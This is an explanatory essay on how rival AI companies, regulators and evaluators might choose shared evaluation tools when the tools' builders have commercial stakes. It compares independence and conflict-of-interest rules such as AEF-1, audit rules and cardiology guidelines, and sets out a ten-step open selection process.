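# Choosing shared AI evaluation tools when their builders have commercial stakes

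## What is being chosen, who builds it, and how the builders profit

AI evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do and how they behave. Companies advertise new models with the results, buyers use them to compare products, and lawmakers have begun to write the tests into law. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that rely on standard tests, including the one for classifying general-purpose models as a systemic risk.

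Choosing an evaluation tool becomes difficult when parties with opposed interests have to rely on the same result. Suppose two rival laboratories and a regulator need to determine which of two models gives less help to someone planning a cyberattack. Each laboratory has its own test, and neither will accept the other's. The best remaining candidate comes from a start-up that sells training data to one laboratory, and the next best comes from a nonprofit whose main donors own shares in the other. The regulator could build its own test, but slowly and perhaps less skillfully. Whichever test they choose becomes a shared tool, which is a tool whose results several parties with different interests agree to rely on. Its builder will often have a commercial stake, meaning that the builder can gain or lose money depending on what the tool reports or whether it is chosen.

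Few published results have been cross-checked. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) pooled 101,955 published results on 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. That threshold ignores chance variation, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

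### Four kinds of tool

A benchmark is a set of test tasks and a rule for scoring them. MATH-500, for example, has 500 mathematics problems with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The builder decides which tasks to include and how much each one counts, and these choices alone can change which model ranks first. Suppose a benchmark is half programming and half law. Model A scores 90 on programming and 70 on law, and model B scores 76 and 82, so A leads by 80 to 79. If the builder raises the share of law to 60%, the same answers put B ahead by 79.6 to 78.

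Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write this kind of influence as a formula for the weight of test item *j*:

$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda\,\ell_i\,a_{ij}$$

Here ω⁰ is the weight the item would have had without the firm's influence, ℓ is the effort firm *i* puts into influencing the design, *a* marks whether the item suits that firm's strengths, and λ measures how open the design process is to influence. Leaving an item out is the special case in which weights are either zero or one, and Esposito and Zhang suspect that builders mostly tilt tests this way. They conclude that firms will put in more effort as more money depends on the score and as λ rises. In their equations, however, weights change only how noisy the scores are, and a favourable weight doesn't raise the favoured firm's score. Their conclusion therefore depends more on the verbal argument than on the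 algebra. λ is the only term in the formula that a well-run selection process might lower.

A harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model, gives it tools and records what it does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source example. It divides a test into a dataset of questions with target answers, a chain of "solvers" that put the questions to the model (perhaps asking it to reason step by step or criticise its own first answer), and a scorer that marks the outcome. Changing one setting lets the same script test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, which is much of the appeal for anyone comparing them. But a harness also comes with defaults that can affect the results. A low cap on answer length, for example, cuts off a model that reasons at length but not a terse one. Readers can seldom check these settings. In the results that Reuel and colleagues collected,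 95.6% of entries didn't report the cap, and 93.9% didn't report the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers.

An automated judge is an AI model that scores the answers of other models. In one of Inspect's sample questions, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model being tested is asked where she will look for it. The target answer is "pantry", but the model may well reply with two sentences of explanation, so a second model decides whether the reply matches. The builder chooses that second model and writes its instructions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) advises against using the tested model, or any model of the same family, as the judge, because models tend to favour their own answers and others in a similar style. That advice is hard to follow for an AI company that supplies the judge for an evaluation of its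 own models and others.

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal workings rather than only its outputs. A simple example is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical activity and estimates, for instance, whether the model represents its own statement as false. Start-ups such as Goodfire sell more complex interpretability tools. The builder of a probe chooses the concept to look for, the examples that define it, and how strong a signal must be to count as an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer alarms, which makes the model look better. Errors are harder to catch in a probe than in a mathematics test because there is no answer key for a model's internal workings.

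The builder of any of these tools can also give one party early access. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who contributed learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Builders also decide which scores the public sees, what settings those scores are produced under, and when to retire a test that has become awkward.

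Keeping the questions secret helps with some of this, but the builder then has to decide how much weight the hidden questions give each skill. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of six AI companies and 13 benchmarks, comparing public tests with private ones whose hidden questions weighted skills slightly differently. Making the tests private narrowed the gap between scores and what users got out of the models on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. On a clinical benchmark, one of the three, the hidden questions gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, where the simulated companies were already strong, so scores rose while users were no better served. Dave and colleagues set the hidden weights themselves and offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, but it makes it plausible that a well-meaning builder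 could bias a result without noticing.

### Who does what

Five roles matter when several parties choose a shared tool. The builder makes or maintains the tool, the operator runs it on particular models, the funder pays for the building or the running, the selector decides which tool the parties will share, and the tested party owns the model that gets the score. Five different organisations could fill these roles, but in practice even the builder's and operator's roles overlap. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists the blurred line between developing and conducting an evaluation among the main difficulties in deciding who should do the work. The start-up Vals AI, for example, offers "independent evaluation" on its public results page, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, and it runs all of its evaluations and creates many of the benchmarks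 in-house.

In one small case, employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, wrote all of *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark that compares eleven commercial AI systems. Iterate.ai also funded the study and paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models, and the benchmark's own maintainer vouches for the answer key. The paper discloses all this and concedes that readers cannot disprove results from a private set of questions. These disclosures help a rival decide whether to rely on the scores, but they don't give it a way to check them.

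By contrast, often nobody fills the selector's role. Eriksson and colleagues describe how a benchmark that first appears alongside a new model may become the standard simply because the model is popular and other researchers cite it. When that happens, nobody has compared the candidates or asked who paid for them. Many people who depend on the outcome hold none of the five roles. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points to journalists, who use leaderboards to report on AI progress, and to the annotators whose labour goes into the test items.

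### Who builds the tools in late 2026

AI companies build some of the tools themselves and buy others. Anthropic built Petri, which probes models for bad behaviour, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a maker of test software. Start-ups have grown up around these companies, including Vals AI, Goodfire, Scale AI (which sells training data and publishes the SEAL leaderboards) and the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Nonprofit builders include METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Transluce, whose tool Docent helps people analyse agents' behaviour. Consortia include MLCommons, through which competing companies develop benchmarks together, and the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers that produced *Evaluation Cards*.

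Governments entered the field more recently. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was founded in 2024 and completed its first joint guidance in 2026, which advises outside evaluators on selecting benchmarks and making results comparable.

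Inspect is the government tool with the widest reach. The UK AI Security Institute released it in May 2024, and the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to the code, a companion collection of over 200 ready-made tests, and users that include other governments. METR has built its own evaluation platform on top of it. Apollo Research, another evaluator, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves". That convenience would have been just as good a reason to choose a commercial product of equal quality. Inspect's wide adoption is therefore weak evidence that users chose it because its builder has no models to sell.

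No single public body controls all of Inspect. Its creator, J.J. Allaire, is now a founder at Meridian Labs, and a London nonprofit maintains its companion collection of tests, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, the collection's package page. The nonprofit accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance, though anyone else can report faults and upload the logs. Parties that agree to "use Inspect" have agreed on a harness but still have to ask who maintains the tests that run on it.

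### How builders gain or lose

Builders' stakes take at least seven forms, and they do not all pull in the same direction.

| Stake | How the money works | Likely pull on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI models | High scores bring customers and investors | Towards the builder's own models |
| Selling training data or services to model makers | Clients are also tested parties | Towards clients, and towards tests that create demand for the builder's data |
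| Equity in a tested company | Scores move the value of the shares | Towards that company |
| Payment by the tested party | An unhappy client can hire someone else | Towards leniency |
| Dependence on future access | A company can refuse to share its next model | Towards leniency and softer publication |
| Hope of a takeover | The likeliest buyers are AI companies | Towards possible buyers |
| Selling the tool itself | Income grows with the number of users | Towards wide adoption and high switching costs |

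A builder that only sells its tool has no obvious reason to prefer one model to another, so its stake is the least worrying kind for rivals who care about the ranking. It is more worrying for customers who would have to pay to switch tools. Model makers are at the other extreme, because they can gain or lose a great deal from a single score. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

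The data seller's stake is easy to overlook because it affects which subjects get studied. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks claim to cover any of six features of work inside organisations, such as needing someone's approval or information that a colleague holds. The paper calls for more tests that do. Two of its four authors work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert labour for training and testing models and could profit from such tests. The gap may be real, but fewer people measure the gaps that no company is placed to fill.

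The most visible commercial stake is payment by the company being tested. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic had announced it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and had said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

Transluce, a nonprofit, has also received donations from employees of companies whose models it studies. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 it drew 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted gifts, and none of the money came from the companies themselves. The policy bars funders from having editorial control. It allows paid evaluations, though Transluce had carried out none when the policy was last updated.

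Bak-Coleman, a critic of the nonprofit evaluators, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that such ties form a pattern: billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he adds personal stakes, such as a job offer that arrives in the middle of an evaluation. He describes opportunities for influence but does not show that any tie changed a result, and he says his point concerns the structure and how it looks from outside. Researchers who study evaluation can have commercial ties too: one senior author of *Evaluation Cards* lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among his funders. Conflicts can also be political or ideological, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)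 treats these as harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

### What "trusted" could mean

A party that asks for a tool it can trust may simply mean an accurate one, which measures what its builder claims equally well for every model. Someone without a stake can check this by rerunning the test or comparing scores with performance on real work. Reruns are mostly impossible with the information that is public. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of entries lacked at least one necessary setting. They also examined 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported on. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers had filled in none.

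Trust can also mean that the losing party accepts the result, which is a separate matter from whether the tool is accurate. Release reports give a rough sign of this acceptance. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) searches the reports of five competing developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax) for benchmarks that more than one of them chose to include, on the assumption that developers choose benchmarks they consider serious evidence of capability. The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it. But companies decide what goes into their own reports, and a benchmark on which they all look good would pass easily. Acceptance is clearer when a company publishes a score that trails a rival's, and it would be clearer still if a laboratory accepted a regulator's adverse decision without attacking the test.

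A third sense of choosing a tool is continuing to use it after a dispute, such as when a hidden funder comes to light or someone finds errors in the answer key. Release reports from before and after the dispute show which companies stopped citing the tool. Continued citation is harder to interpret. Benchmarks become standard through citation, so a company may keep reporting a score it privately doubts because customers expect to see it.

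METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sets a different test. Staff write down a potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. A survey could measure this public trust directly, but under the policy METR's own staff have to imagine how an outsider would react.

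## Written rules on independence and conflicts of interest

Independence criteria set the conditions of ownership, payment and control that an organisation must meet to count as independent, and conflict-of-interest rules determine what happens when someone has a stake anyway. AI evaluators and AI companies wrote many of their current rules between December 2025 and November 2026. They wrote them mainly for people who test a particular company's models, so the rules only partly cover someone who builds a benchmark for many companies to share.

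Conflict rules range from disclosure to exclusion. Suppose six people know how to design a test for deception in AI models, and four of them own shares in a company whose models the test will rank. A disclosure rule lets all six do the work but requires the four to tell readers about their shares. A recusal rule requires people to withdraw from decisions in which they have a stake, so the four might help write the questions but not decide how to score them. A divestment rule lets the four take part fully once they have sold their shares. An exclusion rule bars the four, so the other two must do all the work.

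### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations that evaluate AI systems or study how to evaluate them. According to Transluce's *Governance*, a list of the nonprofit's policy work, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published its standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), on 4 December 2025.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the "system provider", the company whose model is being tested, has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts, including a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator. The checklist for this requirement includes whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the system provider or a direct competitor.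 Of these ties, only control by the system provider disqualifies an evaluator; it can proceed with the others once it has disclosed them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites Forum members Transluce, METR and the nonprofit SecureBio as early adopters of the standard.

Bak-Coleman read AEF-1 after people involved in the Forum responded to his first essay by referring him to it. He complains that it runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict policy that medical journal editors share takes about one, and that nearly all of its 39 references concern AI and about a third are self-citations. The narrow range of references matters much more than the length, because medicine and auditing have had to deal with many of the same ties. By contrast, Apollo Research, which has also tested OpenAI's models, drew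 many of the ideas in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

### Ownership and control

Section 2.2 covers control by the tested company but not by its rivals. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models, or vice versa, without breaching the section. The evaluator would have to disclose a rival's shareholding but could still do the evaluation. OpenAI has since taken on as an outside assessor Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025, though the public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls it. Bak-Coleman contrasts Section 2.2 with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines for heart disease. Under those rules, a tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one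 in the guideline. A panellist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

The AI Evaluator Forum had already gone further in its September letter on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Under the letter's conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern such an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. Because the wording is plural, this covers the host company's rivals as well as the host. But the letter is a public appeal that people signed in a personal capacity, and an evaluator can fully comply with AEF-1 while ignoring it.

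Inspection bodies, which check things like lifts and pressure vessels, have a more graded system. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for these bodies, sorts them into three types:

- A type A body may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects. Shared owners or directors who could influence the result also disqualify it.
- A type B body is a separate part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation.
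- A type C body belongs to an organisation that makes or uses such items, but it may inspect for outsiders if it keeps the two kinds of work apart.

Under this scheme, a laboratory's in-house testing team would be type B, and a model maker that offers its test software to rivals would be closest to type C. The labels have an advantage over AEF-1's yes-or-no condition because customers can see how close the inspector is to the maker and decide how much closeness to accept.

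### Payment and donations

None of the AI rules bans payment by the tested company outright. Transluce's policy requires both sides to disclose any payment, including free computing credits. The Forum's letter bars pay that depends on the findings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules on auditor independence (Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X) are similar. Companies pay their own auditors, but an auditor loses its independence if it accepts a contingent fee or sells the client certain other services, such as bookkeeping.

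Under conditions Anthropic adopted in October 2026, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Accenture, Anthropic's paid evaluator, is a hard case. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole minimum went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, is much smaller and could come to depend on this work. Accenture as a whole could therefore meet the conditions even if Faculty did not.

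Even with a flat fee, the client can hire someone else, so the Forum's letter calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Two proposals would give the tested company less control over the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now choose their own. A fund run by the companies' association would stop any one company from punishing a critic, but the companies could still do so together.

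Donations are harder to classify. Transluce got much of its 2025 revenue from AI companies' employees, and it deals with such gifts only through disclosure. For each evaluation it publishes, it must disclose whether it has had funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of either. This partly answers Bak-Coleman's objection about rivals. But the policy counts donors as "developer employees" only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in March with a large shareholding and donated in April would not count.

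Money that passes through a charity is harder still to trace. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Those stakes may soon matter more. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. The paper estimates that this could come to $37.8 billion. The co-founders named no recipients. If some of the money reaches evaluators through foundations, an evaluator could truthfully report no funding from Anthropic or its employees even though its main donor's fortune depended on Anthropic's share price.

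### Shares, relatives and jobs

Transluce goes beyond disclosure for its own staff. Its policy recuses anyone who works for an AI developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. Interests held through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant also count. The policy doesn't define "significant". It does define "direct equity", which excludes shares held through diversified funds, but its rules never use the term. Recusal is mandatory only for the developer in question, so an employee with a large holding in Anthropic could evaluate OpenAI's models unless Transluce chose to restrict them further. US audit rules are stricter about size, because a firm loses its independence if a member of the audit team directly holds even one share in the client.

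Bak-Coleman uses an invented family to illustrate conflicts of interest that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal. A brother and sister found an AI company, and their father invests. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. He also worries that he would lose future work if his report were harsh.

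AEF-1's clause on family shareholdings covers the same relatives as Transluce's policy, a group that US audit rules call "immediate family". The audit rules also have a wider category, "close family", which adds parents, siblings and grown children. It applies to large holdings, generally those above 5% of the company, and to relatives with senior accounting jobs at the client. The sister's stake as a co-founder would very probably fall under it. AEF-1 could adopt this category without requiring every evaluator to check the pension investments of more distant relatives, such as cousins.

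The missing look-back period is Bak-Coleman's best-documented criticism. Because the checklist question concerns simultaneous employment, an evaluator who left the tested company last week can answer "no". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He gives three examples:

- One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, and METR recorded "no" for simultaneous employment.
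- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o.
- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

The second and third cases come from the same Transluce and METR projects that the Forum cites as early adoption, so the gap affects the standard's showcase examples. The first case is less damaging than it looks, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR evidently told readers more than that question required. Section 2.4's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is also broader than its checklist, and a conscientious evaluator could read it as covering job offers and recent employers. But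 others could fill in the checklist accurately and disclose nothing more.

Some rules also require a cool-off period, which is a waiting time between working on an evaluation and working for the company concerned, or the other way round. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its protocols for outside assessors. US audit rules cover both directions. If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reports, the firm generally can't audit that client until at least a year has passed. Someone who moves from the client to the audit firm can't take part in auditing any period in which they worked for the client. This second rule avoids setting an arbitrary number of months, and it would suit AI well. A former OpenAI employee couldn't evaluate models that OpenAI trained while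 they worked there, but could evaluate later ones.

### Editorial control and future access

Everyone who has written rules for embedded evaluators agrees that the evaluator should control its own report, but they allow different exceptions. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic's terms for METR, under which the company can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

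OpenAI's terms give it more control over what evaluators publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the nonprofit takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has a similar pilot, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two of its terms: OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

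Both evaluators are at least allowed to tell readers about these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the arrangement. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. AEF-1 may be more useful as a common form for describing evaluations than as a test of an evaluator's independence.

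Under one of OpenAI's terms, the company must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest, which reverses the usual arrangement. OpenAI has good reason to screen them, since an assessor with shares in a rival could leak its secrets. But this lets the tested company decide which conflicts matter, and it could use the same power to turn away a known critic.

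Written rules are least effective against an evaluator's hope of being invited back. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that METR has limited its financial dependence on AI companies but still tests unreleased models only when their makers allow it. Transluce faces the same pressure in its pilot, which began in early December 2026. The two organisations intend to follow it in early 2027 with a larger assessment whose details they haven't settled, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second. Disclosure tells readers about this pressure but doesn't reduce it. Only a right of access that the company can't withdraw would reduce it, and a voluntary standard can't create such a right.

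### Would stricter rules leave too few experts?

The best reply to Bak-Coleman is that strict rules could disqualify most of the people who can do the work. Much of the skill comes from building or testing frontier models, and few people have done that without working for a developer, consulting for one or relying on its permission. An evaluator with no ties but little skill might miss a dangerous behaviour, and so serve the public worse than a capable evaluator with a disclosed tie. Anthropic puts expertise ahead of independence in its list of what evaluators need. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop at which the EU's AI Office also considered expertise and independence together.

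Outside evaluation does rely on few organisations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public reports on their frontier models, and found that the developers had done 68% of them internally. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly across developers, and some had funding from developers they had helped to evaluate. Funding was also more concentrated among a small group of funders than chance would explain. Excluding every evaluator with developer funding would shrink an already small field. But the figures also support Bak-Coleman, because when a few evaluators share a few funders, a bias in one evaluator is likely to appear in the others.

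The shortage argument counts against excluding experts but hardly at all against requiring disclosure. A 48-month look-back like the one *PNAS* uses would disqualify nobody and add only a few lines to a form. The same is true of disclosing job talks, siblings' large shareholdings and donors' stakes, though donors' stakes take more effort to trace. Most of what Bak-Coleman finds missing from AEF-1 could therefore be added without losing much expertise. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether disclosure changes anyone's behaviour.

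A rule barring competitors from controlling an evaluator would be more burdensome, but it would apply to organisations rather than people. The evaluator could keep its staff and find another investor.

Where experts are scarce, the cardiologists' approach keeps the knowledge of those with ties but limits their power. Cardiology guideline panels have long required the chair and at least half of the members to have no relevant ties. Only two of the six test designers have no ties, so their panel could have at most four members. One of the two without ties would chair it, and the two with shares could discuss the questions but not vote on them. The panel would be smaller than disclosure allows but twice as large as exclusion would leave.

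### Applying the rules to someone who builds a tool

Several rules would affect builders differently from evaluators, because a shared tool covers many developers' models while an evaluation covers one at a time. An evaluator with Anthropic shares can sit out the evaluation of Claude and work on GPT. Someone writing questions for a benchmark that ranks both can't sit out the Anthropic half, because every question affects both scores. They would have to stay out of the whole tool, or at least out of decisions about its content. This makes the shortage of experts a more serious problem for builders.

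The gap concerning competitors, however, becomes smaller. If a benchmark tests systems from both Anthropic and OpenAI, each company is a system provider, so a builder controlled by either would fail section 2.2.

Timing is also a problem because a benchmark can stay in use for years, while an evaluation may last six weeks. A person could write half of a benchmark's questions while employed by a laboratory, leave, and see the finished benchmark used on that laboratory's models a month later. That person would still answer "no" to AEF-1's employment question on the day of the test. A rule for builders would have to count back from the day someone worked on the tool rather than the day someone ran it. It would also need a cool-off period for anyone who has seen the held-out set (the test items a builder keeps from everyone whose model will be tested), since they could take the answers to their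 next employer.

A ban on funders' editorial control over published outputs wouldn't clearly cover early access to the evaluation questions, since a funder can gain from reading them without editing anything.

The table applies each rule to a builder whose tool will test several companies' models.

| Rule | What it would require of the builder | Stakes it would miss or barely touch |
|---|---|---|
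| AEF-1 | No control by any tested company; a published conflict policy; disclosure of current jobs and equity | Past jobs, job offers, donors' shares, hope of a takeover |
| Transluce's policy | No shares in AI developers; disclosure of income and gifts from them and their staff; no shareholders among the people who design the tool | Gifts from former employees, hope of a takeover |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | No frontier company as owner, no other significant business with one, no pay that depends on scores | Hope of a takeover, growth in the tool's own sales |
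| Anthropic's conditions | No equity in a tested company and no dependence on one | Data sales too small to count as dependence, hope of a takeover |
| Cardiology guidelines | No vote on content for anyone with ties to a tested company or its competitors | The builder's own income as an organisation |
| US audit rules | No shares, no contingent fees, no listed side services for tested companies | Fees that clients can decline to renew |
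| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | No part in making, selling, owning or using the tested models | Hope of future access, growth in the tool's own sales |

Some of these rules would be very demanding. The Forum's bar on other significant business would prevent companies that sell training data to the laboratories they test, such as Scale AI, from serving as embedded evaluators. Taken literally, type A's ban on using the inspected item would disqualify almost every builder, because builders now write code with the same models they test, and many use one of them as an automated judge.

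Almost none of these rules cover a builder's hope of being bought by an AI company. A start-up that sells test software may have no shares in AI companies, no income from them and no former employees of theirs on its staff, and still expect one of them to buy it. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo shows that this expectation can be realistic. A builder could address this concern by promising that a neutral steward with no stake in the results would take over maintenance of the tool if a tested company bought the builder. None of the seven rules contains such a promise or deals with a builder's interest in making its tool hard for users to switch away from.

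ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection bodies to calibrate measuring equipment that significantly affects their results, where possible against national or international standards. An inspector therefore has little need to know who owns shares in the company that made a pressure gauge, because calibration would reveal a biased gauge. Reruns and audits of the questions can provide part of this check for a benchmark with a public answer key, and parties can compare an automated judge's verdicts with those of human experts. Interpretability tools have no such reference, so their users have to rely more on rules about the builder.

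## How an open multi-party selection works, step by step

Rules about builders have an effect only if someone applies them when choosing a tool. In an open multi-party selection, several parties apply them together. They publish their criteria, let anyone submit a tool, open the candidates to public review and make the final decision jointly. The US government has chosen encryption methods through contests of this kind.

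The most detailed rules for sharing such a decision come from technical standards. In Circular A-119, OMB (2016), the US president's budget office, tells federal agencies to prefer "voluntary consensus standards" to standards that the government writes for itself. The bodies that produce them must have five attributes:

- **Openness:** interested parties can take part without discrimination and can see how the process works.
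- **Balance:** a broad range of parties takes part, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- **Due process:** the body has public written procedures, gives adequate notice and time to review drafts, and resolves conflicts impartially.
- **Appeals:** someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- **Consensus:** the members reach "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

OMB counts test methods as standards, so these attributes suit AI evaluation fairly well. But they describe a body whose members write a standard together. A panel that picks one of several finished tools needs more protection against influence from the tools' owners.

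Suppose two rival AI companies, Lab A and Lab B, form a panel with a government institute and a nonprofit to agree on a test of how much AI models help someone plan a cyberattack. Lab A owns tool X, and Lab B owns part of the company behind tool Y. Tool Z comes from a second nonprofit that is not on the panel. The panel could follow ten steps, each of which makes a particular abuse harder.

| Step | Abuse it guards against |
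|---|---|
| 1. Agree what to measure | A party redefines the goal to suit its favourite tool |
| 2. Publish criteria before seeing candidates | Someone writes the criteria around one product |
| 3. Open the call to everyone | Insiders keep out an unwelcome competitor |
| 4. Require declarations of interest and licence terms | A voter hides a tie, or the winning builder raises its price |
| 5. Test the candidates in public | A builder advertises results that nobody can reproduce |
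| 6. Let rivals attack the candidates | A builder keeps quiet about a weakness |
| 7. Decide by a stated rule | The strongest party picks the voting method after seeing the scores |
| 8. Publish the reasons | The panel ignores inconvenient evidence |
| 9. Hear appeals | A majority breaks its own rules |
| 10. Fix a review date and a way to replace the tool | The winner keeps its position after the tool has stopped working |

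### Agreeing what to measure and how to judge the candidates

"Help with a cyberattack" could mean finding flaws in software, writing working attack code or coaching a beginner. If X is best at measuring the first and Y the second, each lab will argue for the definition that suits its own tool once it has seen the candidates. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, joint guidance from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore puts the definition first. Evaluators should decide why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, state what they are leaving out, and measure each skill separately.

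They should survey the available benchmarks only after that. For each one, they should document what it is supposed to measure and whether it does, reading individual questions where they can. They should check that it is neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between models, that it has enough varied questions, and that models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They should also consider its cost and whether it works with different AI systems.

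None of these selection steps involves checking who built, owns or paid for the benchmark, so an evaluator could follow all of them and still choose a test that belongs to one of the tested companies. The guidance also leaves out tests of AI agents, which a panel interested in cyberattacks would want. The guidance is a good source of quality criteria, but the panel has to add its own criteria for independence.

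Thurnherr and colleagues combine the two. Their memo gives nine criteria, under eight headings, for deciding who should develop a new evaluation. Four headings relate to the risk: the expertise it requires, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the developer has an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four relate to the method: access to models, cost, technical skill, and how easily others can verify the result.

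They then ask which possible developers are capable of the work, and which of those are most suitable. Suitability depends on how fast a developer can work and whether it is independent enough for the risk at stake. If a capable developer's interests conflict with the public's, they ask whether a public body would notice that the evaluation didn't work, and how soon. If a test needs classified knowledge of biological weapons, they conclude that government bodies should develop it themselves. If it uses only unclassified information, they would fund outsiders and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

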